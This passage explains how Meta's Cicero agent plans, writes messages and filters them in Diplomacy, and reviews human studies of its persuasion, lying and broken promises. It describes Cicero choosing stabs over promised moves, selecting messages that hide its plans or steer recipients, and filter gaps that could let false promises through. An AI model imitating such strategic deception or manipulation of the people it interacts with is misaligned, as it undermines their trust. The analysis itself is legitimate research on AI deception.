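This threshold is less than 5% of the average player's score of 0.143. Suppose six players have five centers each and the seventh has four. A player with five centers would score 0.151 if the game ended there. Taking one center from another player with five would raise that score to 0.214, a gain about ten times the threshold. Even if the anchor gave the promised move a probability of 0.999 and the alternative 0.001, the threshold would be only about 0.021.

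Cicero sometimes keeps its word even when breaking it would gain a center, because u(*a*) also reflects what is likely to happen later. An attack that starts a damaging war can have a lower expected score than peace. This restraint comes from the value function, and the term for human habits adds little.

Brown and colleagues describe this second term as keeping Cicero's orders consistent with its dialogue, but it measures how likely a person would be to give those orders after the same conversation. The two usually agree, since people mostly do what they say they will. But the formula doesn't represent promises or whether Cicero made one, so if people usually break a certain kind of promise, the term favors breaking it. If the anchor assigned a probability of 0.6 to a stab and 0.4 to the promised move, Cicero would choose the stab even if its expected score were up to 0.0012 lower.

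Cicero's plan can also change after it makes a promise and before the turn ends, because it replans with each new message. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, acknowledged in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that "sometimes it changes its mind."

### Practice games without messages

Cicero's value function was trained through self-play without messages, because simulating conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Human games alone weren't enough to train it, because the records contained only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is a very noisy guide to the value of a position halfway through.

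Cicero's self-play had no messages, which could have led it to misjudge positions. Players who can talk coordinate their moves much better, so a position with a potential ally is worth more to them. Meta's researchers dealt with this by changing the anchor used in self-play. They trained a network on the orders of all seven players together, including orders from games with messages, although the network never saw the messages. During self-play, they set it to predict orders for games with messages rather than silent ones.

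Suppose human allies who can talk match their moves and supports 90% of the time. A network that predicts each player separately might know only that each of two arrangements is equally common, so its players would match half the time. A network that predicts both players together learns to match 90% of the time, as if they had talked. The researchers then improved this joint policy with a version of piKL:

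probability of all players' orders ∝ τ(all players' orders) × exp(sum of the players' expected scores / λ)

The pull toward τ now preserves the connections between players' orders as well as each player's habits. Seven players with 35 candidates each would give 64 billion combinations to calculate, so training used samples and moved the policy only slightly toward the result each time.

The new value function did best where players coordinated. When Brown and colleagues tested it against six imitators that coordinated their moves, the agent using it scored 55%, compared with 47% using a value function trained by Diplodocus's method. Among programs that planned independently, the agent scored 22% with the new function and 26% with the other, because the values the new one had learned assumed coordination. Self-play still improved on learning from human games alone. Replacing Cicero's value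 function with one learned only from human games cut its score against six imitators from 32.0% to 25.8%.

Cicero learned the average effect of talking from this method, but nothing about the effects of particular messages. No copy made a promise in self-play, so none could lose an ally by breaking one. The value function takes recent orders as input, so it can learn that an attack makes an enemy, but not that the same attack does more damage to a relationship if the attacker had promised peace.

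### What the planner leaves out

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders. It doesn't model how its messages could affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game. They suggest that modeling these effects might let it use dialogue more strategically.

Suppose Cicero and Italy have been allies for several years, and Cicero is considering a stab. After the stab, Italy may send an angry message, and the anchor model will predict an attack from it, so Cicero can respond to the broken alliance. But when Cicero decides whether to stab, it doesn't estimate how much less Italy will believe it in later years. The Sanctioning Agents described earlier had a crude rule for this: they held a breach against a partner for the rest of the game. Cicero has no such rule for itself or for others.

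Adam Lerer, another of Cicero's developers, connected this weakness to the team's decision to abandon deception. In a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, he said Cicero was not very good at working out how much a particular lie would hurt later cooperation.

### Where each part came from

Cicero's forecasts combine all three sources of a model of other players:

| Part of the forecast | Source |
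|---|---|
| What people do after a particular conversation | Imitated |
| How players coordinate when they can talk | Imitated, then adjusted through self-play |
| What a position is worth to each player | Learned from reward, with play kept close to human habits |
| The assumption that players want points but partly follow habit | Hand-specified |
| The range of λ and its adjustment for uncertainty | Hand-specified |
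| Which conversations each player knows about | Hand-specified |

Cicero learned to interpret messages entirely by imitating human players. It learned the value of positions from wins and losses, but it did not learn from them whether it had been right to believe another player.

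## How Cicero turns plans into messages

Cicero's planner produces orders, and a language model writes the English messages to other players. A model trained only to imitate people would write what players usually write in similar conversations, even if it didn't fit Cicero's plan. Meta's researchers therefore trained Cicero's model to write messages that fit a given set of moves, called an intent. During play, the planner supplies the intent, and several filters check each draft before Cicero sends it.

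### What an intent contains

Brown and colleagues define the intent of a message as the actions its sender and recipient will most likely take if nobody says anything more. The intent covers the current turn through the next turn in which units move. Suppose France asks Germany to move its army from Munich to Burgundy. The intent includes that move, orders for Germany's other units, and orders for all of France's units.

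An intent is therefore two lists of orders. It doesn't include France's reason for the request or anything France wants Germany to believe. The researchers considered richer intents that could specify a tone or a third player's moves. These would have been harder to attach to human messages and harder for the planner to choose. They might also have led the language model to write kinds of messages that were rare in its training data.

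Meta's researchers took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it further on webDiplomacy messages. It learned to predict each message from the intent, the board, recent orders, the sender's conversations with all six other players, and the sender's rating from 1 to 5. During play, Cicero always sets the rating to 5, so the model imitates roughly the best fifth of players. For the first message of a game, when there is no conversation to continue, the model also receives two sample messages written by experts.

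In one opening position, the researchers gave Cicero several plans for England. One plan sends an army to Norway and makes an aggressive move against Russia in the Barents Sea. Given this plan, Cicero mentions both moves to Germany but asks Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. The message to Russia fits the plan but leaves out the part Russia would most want to know, so basing a message on a plan doesn't make Cicero reveal the whole plan.

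### Labeling 12.9 million messages

The webDiplomacy records contain messages and orders but no intents, so the researchers had to work out an intent for every message. Labeling each message with the orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn would produce wrong intents when a player lied, or was sincere but changed plans later in the turn. Suppose Italy promises to hold in Piedmont and then attacks Marseilles. The promise would be labeled with an attack, and after enough such examples, the language model would learn to write friendly promises whenever its intent was an attack.

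The researchers instead trained a separate model to read a conversation and predict the orders that go with it. To keep this labeling model from learning what liars do, they gave every turn in its training data a lie score and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The score estimates how likely it is that one player will open the next turn by accusing another:

lie score = highest value, over all pairs of players, of [total probability of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn"]

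These probabilities come from a dialogue model that reads the turn's messages and orders. If Italy promises to hold and then attacks, an angry message from France becomes much more likely, so the turn gets a high score.

The score is a prediction, so a turn can score highly even if the victim never complained. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in an essay republished by Communications of the ACM, instead describe the filter as checking the later conversation for accusations. The filter would still miss lies that nobody is likely to discover, such as a false report of a third player's plans. It could also remove honest turns in which someone changed their mind. The 5% is only a cutoff and doesn't measure how often people lie.

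The trained model labels a message in three steps:

1. It receives the conversation only up to that message, so later changes of plan have no effect.
2. The researchers add two invented messages at the end, in which each player tells the other "I've entered those orders."
3. The model predicts the sender's orders from the sender's conversations with everyone, and the recipient's orders from the conversation between the two players only.

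To test the labels, the researchers wrote down by hand the orders mentioned in 194 messages and checked whether the predicted orders included them. They added each improvement in turn:

| Labeling model | Predictions that included the orders in the message |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained to write Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Adding the invented agreement | 93% |
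| Removing the 5% of turns with the highest lie scores | 97% |

Removing likely lies corrected about 8 of the 194 labels, while the other two changes corrected about 31. Lies are rare, but these 8 labels may include the ones that matter most for Cicero's honesty.

The researchers removed turns only from the labeling model's training data. The data that taught Cicero to write still contained lies, each labeled with what the liar claimed to be doing. Italy's false promise to hold in Piedmont, for example, would be labeled with a plan to hold, so the language model would learn that a player who plans to hold promises to hold. The model had no rule against lying, but the labels kept it from seeing the connection between planning an attack and promising peace.

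The invented agreement has a similar effect on requests. If France asks Germany to move to Burgundy and Germany refuses, the label still shows Germany moving there. The language model therefore learns to treat the recipient's half of an intent as something to ask for or agree on, and the planner can make a request by putting the orders it wants in that half.

### Choosing what to ask for

Cicero's own half of the intent consists of the orders it currently plans to give. Brown and colleagues say this makes Cicero as honest as possible and helps it coordinate, but can also reveal an attack to the victim. It can also produce strange messages, because people rarely announce an attack beforehand and the language model therefore has few examples to imitate.

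The recipient's half is not simply Cicero's forecast of what the recipient will do. Cicero selects it as follows:

1. It takes the recipient's orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the likeliest ones, according to the planner's forecast.
2. It keeps those that also pass this test under another model, which predicts the intent of the next message a person would send in this conversation.
3. From the remaining orders, it chooses those that give Cicero the highest expected score, assuming that Cicero carries out its own plan.

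If no orders pass both tests, Cicero uses the intent that a person would most likely have had.

Suppose Cicero is playing France and is about to write to Italy, whose army is in Piedmont. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Italy's orders | Probability in the planner's forecast | Probability that a person would write with this in mind | France's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
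| Hold in Piedmont | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Attack Marseilles | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Move to Tyrolia | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Italy's three options are to attack Marseilles, move to Tyrolia or hold. All three pass the 0.06 cutoff for the planner's forecast. The other model has a cutoff of 0.05, which rules out the attack because French players rarely invite Italy to take Marseilles. Of the remaining two, the move to Tyrolia is better for France. Cicero will therefore write a message consistent with that move, perhaps suggesting it, even though it predicts that Italy will hold.

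Cicero tries to persuade the recipient by requesting the orders that would help Cicero most, among those that the recipient might give and a person might suggest. The planner's forecast includes highly calculating types of player, so it can treat orders that would benefit Italy as possible even if people rarely give them. This makes a request more likely to suit both sides. However, Cicero doesn't calculate at this stage whether asking will change Italy's mind. It chose its own orders on the assumption that Italy would probably hold, and it will plan again once Italy replies.

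In a test game against one of the paper's authors, Cicero played France and was competing with Turkey for Tunis. It told Turkey to take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey objected that these targets were impossible, Cicero listed two fleet moves that would prepare an attack on Rome, and Turkey agreed. An intent can supply the moves in an argument like this but not the reasons for them, so when Cicero added that Austria would then collapse, the language model was imitating how people argue.

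The planner also has little control over what Cicero says about later turns. To save time, Cicero uses a model that imitates people to fill in the intent for those turns, starting from the current turn's plan. If Cicero tells Italy that it will help with an attack next year, it may not have calculated whether helping would be a good idea.

### Filtering out nonsense

Even when given an intent, the language model made many mistakes. In one game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then said it was not a fan of that move. Italy, again played by one of the paper's authors, pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea. Since Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, even a low error rate would have produced several mistakes that could lose it an ally.

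The researchers trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from faulty ones. To produce the faulty messages, they replaced place names or countries, or had a weaker language model fill in missing words without seeing the board. Some classifiers specialize in detecting wrong numbers, misplaced negatives or bad explanations, and another detects replies that don't follow from the conversation. If any of the 16 flags a draft message, Cicero discards it.

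The filter was very strict. Brown and colleagues tuned it on 1,448 messages, of which experts had marked 348 as nonsense. With the final settings, it caught 90% of the nonsense but blocked 63% of all messages, which implies that it also blocked about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. Nonsense fell from 24% of the messages to about 6% of those that passed. Blocking a good draft does little harm because the language model can write another, and at this rate it needs an average of 2.7 attempts to get one through. On a separate set of 362 messages, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense. In Meta's evaluation games with people, it blocked 53% of Cicero's drafts.

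Despite its strictness, the filter showed little sign of limiting Cicero to short, safe messages such as "ok", which rarely contain errors. Among messages of at least 30 characters, filtering lowered the median length by only 1.7%.

Simpler rules block offensive language, exact repetitions, and very short messages that start a conversation or follow another short one. They also block about 100 words and phrases such as "timezone" and "previous game", because people often chat about these topics and Cicero would have to make up the details.

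### Checking a draft against the plan

The language model sometimes ignores its intent, so another filter checks whether a draft makes Cicero's plan less believable. It uses a model that predicts orders from conversations and calculates

change = probability of Cicero's planned orders with the draft included − their probability without it

Cicero discards a draft message if sending it would lower the probability the model gives to Cicero's planned orders by more than 0.005. Suppose Cicero plans to attack Italy, and the model gives those orders a probability of 0.20. If a draft promising peace would lower this to 0.08, Cicero discards it because the drop is 0.12.

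Contradictions of this kind were rare. The researchers found 20 in 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people. The filter caught 13 of the 20, or 65%, though that rate comes from a small sample. It also blocked 24% of the other messages, or about 240, so only about one in 20 blocked messages contradicted the plan. In Meta's evaluation games with people, the filter blocked about 19% of drafts.

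The filter's threshold may also have left a gap. If the filter measures the change as a simple difference in probability, as the supplement to the Cicero paper describes, then a plan with a probability below 0.005 can never fail the check, because its probability can't fall by that much. The model has to predict a player's whole set of orders, so a surprising attack by a player with many units could easily have a probability that low, and the filter would then let through a promise of peace. The filter also checks only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so it can't catch a promise about next year that Cicero has no plan to keep.

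### Choosing messages for their effect

A message that matches Cicero's plan can still hurt it by warning an enemy. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing that you are about to play rock in rock-paper-scissors. They added a value filter that estimates how each draft would change the recipient's behavior:

1. The language model writes eight drafts.
2. For each draft, the planner works out how people would usually act if Cicero sent it, then repeats its search to predict what the recipient will do.
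3. Cicero calculates the expected score of its planned orders against each prediction.
4. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero drops the worst three and picks one of the other five at random.

We can try this on the earlier example in which France plans to move its Marseilles army to Spain. This is worth 0.21 to France if Italy leaves Marseilles alone and 0.12 if Italy attacks. Three of the eight drafts might have these invented effects:

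| What France writes to Italy | Predicted chance of an attack on Marseilles | France's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The Marseilles army is going to Spain | 40% | 0.174 |
| France would like peace this year | 30% | 0.183 |
| Austria looks weak, and Italy should attack it | 15% | 0.197 |

The best and worst drafts differ by more than 0.02, so the filter applies and would probably remove the message about Spain. All three drafts are consistent with France's plan, but the filter favors the one that draws Italy's attention elsewhere. Without the filter, Cicero's honest intents might lead it to disclose the plan in full.

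Cicero comes closest to calculating how to persuade someone when it filters its messages. Brown's group say the filter selects messages that influence the recipient's behavior to Cicero's benefit. They also acknowledge that conversational programs might learn to manipulate people, though Cicero's intents contain only plans for a board game.

Cicero can predict these effects without representing what Italy believes about France. It uses its usual forecasting method, which also keeps the filter from favoring unrealistic requests. If a draft asks Italy to give up a center for nothing, the planner won't predict that Italy will obey just because people who received similar requests often did.

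The researchers limited the filter's influence by setting its thresholds so that it would apply about 15% of the time. It removes bad drafts but does not pick the best one. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time. However, the messages experts prefer are not necessarily the ones that persuade opponents.

### Deciding whether to write

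Before Cicero writes anything, a scheduler decides whether to contact each player. It is another model trained on human games, and it uses the conversation and the board to predict whether a person would write and, if so, how long they would wait. Cicero ignores the predicted waiting time because the game records didn't show when turns began or ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline.

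The scheduler would also have made Cicero send too few messages. The top 5% of players on webDiplomacy send almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the researchers added two rules. In the first two years, Cicero tries to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it writes to any player with whom its initial plan includes a supporting order, a convoy or a joint attack.

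The scheduler itself didn't use Cicero's plans as input, so a plan to attack had no direct effect on whether Cicero wrote to a player. This may have hidden a common warning sign. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a commentary by an experienced online player, describes how people tend to write long messages to their allies and become curt or silent with someone they are about to stab. Cicero had less of this habit, though the rule about cooperative plans could still have made it somewhat more talkative with its allies.

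### Expert ratings of the messages

Two expert players rated messages from three versions of Cicero's language model in 126 situations to test whether intents improved the messages. One version received only the conversation, another also received the board and recent orders, and the full version received an intent as well. None of the messages had gone through the filters.

| Language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
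|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the board and recent orders | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With intents as well | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Information about the board did the most to prevent impossible statements. Intents mainly helped keep messages consistent with the plan, raising the number that were consistent from 105 to 117 of the 126. Most were consistent even without an intent, probably because many were too general to contradict the plan. The 37% of messages rated high quality is a better result than it may appear, because a message had to be notably better than what an average person would write.

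The experts co-wrote the paper and chose situations they found interesting, but they didn't know which model had written each message. With 126 situations, the gain in consistency with the plan is probably real, while the eight-point gain in quality from adding intents could be partly luck. None of these ratings measured whether a message would convince anyone.

### The 2022 league

Meta entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy. From August 19 to October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Negotiations lasted five minutes per turn, and players could not see each other's usernames.

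Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The opponents' average is low partly because Cicero's is high, so a fairer comparison is with an equal share among seven players, 14.3%. Cicero ranked 10th by average score among the 83 participants, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 46 participants with more than one game it ranked fourth, in the top 10%. Among the 19 with at least five games it ranked second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games.

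Cicero won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants that was part of the league. Participants were ranked by the average of their best three games and could play at most six. Only six of them played five or more games, so the others had fewer chances to replace a bad result.

The other players knew that webDiplomacy took part in AI research, but not that a program was playing in their game. Brown and colleagues expected people who knew to try to identify the program and treat it differently. The researchers told everyone about the program afterward. No message during the games suggested that a player had noticed, although one person said after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot.

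The game format probably helped Cicero. Marcus and Davis argue that short turns favor a computer, presumably because players negotiate less, and that people might still be better in longer games. *On the Diplomacy AI* adds that games ended after 1908, which many players may not have planned for early enough, and that Cicero's opponents had no chance to learn its habits. If they had known that it rarely takes revenge, for example, they could have attacked it more freely. Given these objections, the result is real but limited to short, anonymous games.

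### Did Cicero's messages help it win?

Cicero played every league game with its planner, language model and filters all working, so we can't tell from its score how much each part contributed. It might have won mainly through better tactics, with messages just good enough to keep other players from turning against it. Diplodocus had scored 27% against people in games where nobody could send messages, so good planning alone can produce a similar lead in such games. But a silent player in Cicero's league would have faced six people who could make agreements with one another, and might have done much worse.

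Meta's tests against other programs don't settle the question either. Cicero usually scored 32.0% against six imitators, but it scored 35.8% without the nonsense classifiers and 35.5% without intents or any filters. Removing these components made its messages worse but let it send more of them, which by itself raises its score against imitators. Brown and colleagues therefore warn that games against imitators may not be a reliable way to judge changes to Cicero's dialogue.

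A Cicero agent playing against six copies of Cicero scored about the same with intents (14.3%) as without them (14.5%). A version that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5%. Communication evidently helped in these games, but the comparison does not separate the benefit of understanding other players from the benefit of persuading them.

People may also have responded to how much Cicero wrote. *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that players value detailed messages because they show that someone is willing to spend time on an alliance. In a five-minute turn, a person can write such messages to only a few neighbors, while Cicero can write them to all six other players. If the amount of writing won people over, the content of Cicero's proposals may have mattered less than its design suggests.

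To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the same planner in games against people and change only what it could say. The league didn't include this comparison, though a later set of games with people came closer to it.

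## Human games with Cicero that measured persuasion and lying

Cicero scored about twice as much as its human opponents in the 2022 league, but nobody recorded whether its messages changed what those people did. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games to find out. They asked players for their plans before anyone wrote a message, and had them mark which messages were lies. Cicero won most of the games, but people were better at changing each other's plans.

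### Recording plans, promises and lies

Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited players on Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Turns lasted ten minutes, and most games ended after 14 movement turns. Unlike the league's players, these players knew they would face a program.

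Wongkamjan's group marked lies using a method from Peskov and colleagues (2020), who collected 12 human games for *It Takes Two to Lie*. Senders label each message as they write it, and recipients label the messages they think are lies. Peskov's group defined lying as saying something you know is false in order to deceive the listener. Wongkamjan's group also let people mark broken commitments, hedging about an alliance, and anything else that felt deceptive to them. Cicero can't label its own messages, so the study has no count of Cicero's deliberate lies.

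The researchers therefore needed a measure that worked for both kinds of player. They trained a parser to turn English messages into a formal notation that shows which unit is supposed to do what. Its training data came from 8,878 messages in Peskov's games, and about half of those messages contained no move. The parser's output scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with human annotators, up from 22.8 before it was trained on Diplomacy messages.

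With the parsed messages, the researchers could look for two things:

- **Broken commitment:** a player says they will give an order, or agrees to give it, and their final orders don't include it.
- **Persuasion:** a player suggests an order that the recipient hadn't planned, and the recipient's final orders include it.

Suppose Italy plans to hold in Piedmont and France suggests a move to Tyrolia. If Italy makes the move, France has persuaded it. If Italy agrees to the move but attacks Marseilles instead, Italy has broken a commitment. To test whether other players persuaded Cicero, the researchers treated the intents it uses to generate messages as its initial plans.

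### Cicero's win record

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 59% of the seats, so if every seat had been equally likely to win, it would have won about 14 games on average and had only about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Cicero won from 20% of its seats, and humans won from at most 6% of theirs.

Cicero also finished with more supply centers, on average, whichever power it played:

| Power | People | Cicero |
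|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Some of these averages come from very few games. People played England only five times, for example, and France 14 times.

Wongkamjan and colleagues say the win record strongly suggests that Cicero's strategy is superhuman. The gap in these games may exaggerate how much better Cicero plays than a strong human, though, because people were usually outnumbered by copies of Cicero, and earlier agents did much better when playing with copies of themselves than with other players. Cicero can also do well without copies of itself, as it did in the league, where it played alone against six people.

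### Whose suggestions changed plans

People and Cicero each tried to persuade others in around 8% of their messages. The table shows how often they succeeded, along with the study's measures of honesty. The shares of messages marked as lies are recalculated here for each kind of recipient.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Suggestions that succeeded | Broken commitments | Marked as lies by the sender | Suspected by the recipient |
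|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% | 5.3% | – |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.8% | – | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.6% | – | – |

People's suggestions to each other were about twice as likely to succeed as Cicero's suggestions to people. Cicero may have partly made up for this by sending people three times as many messages as they sent each other. At these rates, it changed a human plan about 60 times over the 24 games, while people changed one another's plans about 40 times.

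The persuasion measure was fairly accurate. In a sample of messages that the researchers checked, 81% of the cases it detected were correct, and it detected 72% of the real ones. But it covers only messages that get someone to give a specific new order that turn. If a friendly message from France makes Italy hold instead of attacking Marseilles as planned, France gains a lot, but the measure doesn't count the message because it didn't suggest an order. The measure also leaves out messages that keep Italy from changing a peaceful plan and alliances that pay off three years later.

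This could put Cicero at a disadvantage. It chooses its requests from orders that its planner already rates as fairly likely, so some will match what the recipient was going to do anyway. If the researchers counted those requests as attempts, the requests could only lower Cicero's success rate. However, some successes may be coincidences, because a player can change their mind and choose the suggested order independently.

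### Lies, broken promises and suspicion

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, yet Cicero broke fewer detectable commitments than they did. Their suspicions were not very reliable. People marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and the recipients suspected only five of these. Recipients suspected 162 messages from people in all, and if they had picked that many at random, they would have caught about three of the lies.

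People lied to Cicero in 5.3% of their messages and to each other in 2.0%. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. But players in Peskov's human-only games marked about 4.9% of their messages as lies, close to the rate toward Cicero. People may have treated Cicero much like any opponent and been unusually honest with the few other humans on the board. The two studies defined lies differently, so the comparison is rough.

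The evidence that Cicero was more honest than people comes entirely from broken commitments, and the detector for these was weak. In a sample of 4,792 messages, experts found 28 lies. The detector caught 20 of them but also flagged 19 other messages. In one mistake, Italy agreed to retreat if Turkey drove its unit out of Serbia, and the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia.

Only about half of the broken commitments it detected were real. If that proportion was the same for Cicero and for people, correcting for false detections and missed cases gives broken commitments in about 0.5% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.1% of people's messages to each other, which would still make people less reliable. These percentages are of all messages, including the many that promise nothing, so the share of promises each side broke must be higher, and the gap between the two sides could be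 different.

A broken commitment also isn't the same as a lie. Experts read 1,611 messages that people had sent in four of the games and judged 16 to be lies. The senders had marked 75 as lies, and only three messages were on both lists. In one case, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved in. The player may have meant it and later changed their mind. A player can also lie without committing to any specific order, for example by falsely promising friendship. The detector can't catch these lies, and according to the study, people often lie about relationships.

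### Could people spot the program?

During play, people guessed which opponents were Cicero. The researchers scored the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of a player's "Cicero" guesses that were right with the share of Ciceros the player found, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and even people playing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly.

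These scores are less impressive than they look, because most opponents were Cicero. In a game with three people and four Ciceros, a human player who labeled all six opponents as Cicero would be right about four and miss none, which gives an F-score of 0.80. In a survey after the games, only 29% of responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

The players' behavior is better evidence. They lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, which would be hard to explain if they couldn't tell Cicero from a human at all.

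### How much of Cicero's success is strategy?

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy rather than communication. In an interview with his institute, quoted by Lee in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, co-author Jonathan May called what Cicero says over a game "garbage" and said that Cicero doesn't react much to what other players say. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a paper on general-purpose language models as players, takes the study's result to suggest that special training in communication may matter less than people had thought.

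The main evidence comes from 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three powers could send messages and four were silent. The researchers compared three kinds of messages, with 60 games for each:

- Cicero's normal messages
- only those messages that the parser could turn into game actions
- random messages from old human games

Messages about game actions did best, but they led to only 0.2 more supply centers than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centers, 14 times as large.

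However, we can't infer from the value of playing France whether talking helps. The confidence interval is also consistent with a gain of almost a full center, which is large given that the average power has fewer than five. More importantly, the recipients were all Cicero, which rarely adopts suggestions from anyone. Messages could make little difference among such players and still matter a lot among people. Even in games among copies of Cicero, Brown and colleagues had found that it did worse when it could neither send nor read messages.

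In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games on webDiplomacy, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more centers that year. The link was strongest for discussing moves, with a correlation of 0.24. Eventual winners also negotiated more than losers, even among players with similar numbers of centers. Negotiating may not have caused the gains, since a player who is doing well may have more to discuss and more people who want to talk.

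The 24 games show that Cicero can beat people while being less persuasive than they are, but not that it would have won as often without sending messages. Testing that would require games against people in which only Cicero's messages change. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten such games, with Cicero's messages limited to information about moves.

### Cicero as an adviser

The same group came closer to separating moves from messages by turning Cicero into an adviser, called Pholus, in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024). Pholus shows a player the orders and messages that Cicero would produce in their place, and updates this advice whenever the player sends a message.

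The experiment had 12 games and 41 players, some experienced and others new to Diplomacy. Copies of Cicero filled the other seats and won eight of the games. Each turn, the researchers randomly assigned each player to receive advice on moves, messages, both, or neither. They then estimated how each assignment affected the number of supply centers a player gained or lost that turn, adjusting for the player's experience, the power they played, and the stage of the game.

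Players did best with both move and message advice, and slightly better than usual with move advice alone. No advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centers per turn, and message advice alone also had a negative effect. In the five games where novices received both kinds, only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four, novices finished with more centers than they started with.

Players also used the moves more than the messages:

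| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These figures understate the influence of the messages, because players often rewrote them. When Pholus suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", one player sent the same question in slightly different words.

In other cases, the player had a better idea of whom to talk to. An Italian player had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it the next turn. Russia asked about the attack, and Pholus suggested plausible but evasive replies. The player ignored them and asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept Warsaw.

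This experiment supports the view that Cicero's moves are more useful than its messages, and random assignment strengthens the evidence. But it measured gains only in the turn when the advice appeared, and a message that builds trust may help much later, when the player is in a different setting. The messages may also have fit the players' plans poorly. Gu and colleagues note that Pholus sometimes recommended hostile moves against a power the player wanted as an ally, and that it can't account for a broad goal, such as allying with Germany against Austria.

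Beating someone at Diplomacy and persuading them require different kinds of information. If Cicero puts the chance of an Italian attack on Marseilles at 40%, it can choose a good defense without information about why Italy might attack. To persuade Italy not to attack, Cicero would need information about what would change this particular player's mind, such as a fear of Austria or doubts about a French promise. Cicero has no separate model of those fears and doubts, even when it compares draft messages for their likely effect. That could explain why it wins without being very persuasive. But neither study measured how accurately Cicero forecast people's orders, so we should be careful about crediting its wins to good predictions when some of its advantage may come from better tactics.

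### Using Cicero's values to detect lies

Cicero's value function can also show when an offer is suspiciously good. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example in which Austria begs Italy to support the Austrian unit in Serbia against Turkey, but secretly plans to attack the Italian unit in Trieste. Their detector calculates the three numbers described earlier. If the request were honest, Italy would gain 0.054 by supporting Austria instead of attacking Vienna (the bait). If betrayed, Italy would lose 0.102 (the switch). Austria's attack would be worth 0.011 more to Austria if Italy went along with the request (the edge).

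The researchers compared the detector with a general-purpose language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on the same 1,000 test messages from Peskov's games, 8% of which were lies. Llama also received the orders that Cicero's planner expected from the sender. In one version, Llama classified messages as deceptive or not without a fixed rule. In the other, it flagged a message when at least half of the sender's expected orders differed from what the message proposed.

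| Method | Flagged messages that were lies | Lies found |
|---|---|---|
| Detector using Cicero's values | 95% | 24% |
| The same, with proposals corrected by hand | 96% | 30% |
| Llama, judging freely | 10% | 55% |
| Llama, comparing the message with expected orders | 15% | 7% |

Llama's free judgments were barely better than chance, since it flagged almost half of all messages. Comparing a message with Cicero's forecast didn't help much either. A player usually has several reasonable moves, so an honest promise will often name a different move from the one a planner predicts. Llama also misread some of the orders, so its poor results don't mean the forecasts were useless.

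The detector's 95% figure is based on only 20 flagged messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran it on messages from Meta's collection of about 40,000 webDiplomacy games, which have no lie labels. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers who compared the promises with the final orders confirmed 73% of these as deceptive. The researchers hope such warnings could prompt players to reconsider an offer, but they haven't tested this in live games.

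The detector's one false alarm in the first test came from a message Germany sent to Russia. Germany said that Austria had asked for help against Warsaw, recommended that Russia attack Galicia, and promised not to interfere. Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. The detector's three numbers estimate what each side would gain or lose from a betrayal, and they are the same whether or not the sender plans one, so only the wording of the message could have shown that Germany was sincere.

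## Cicero's reported deceptions and what produced them

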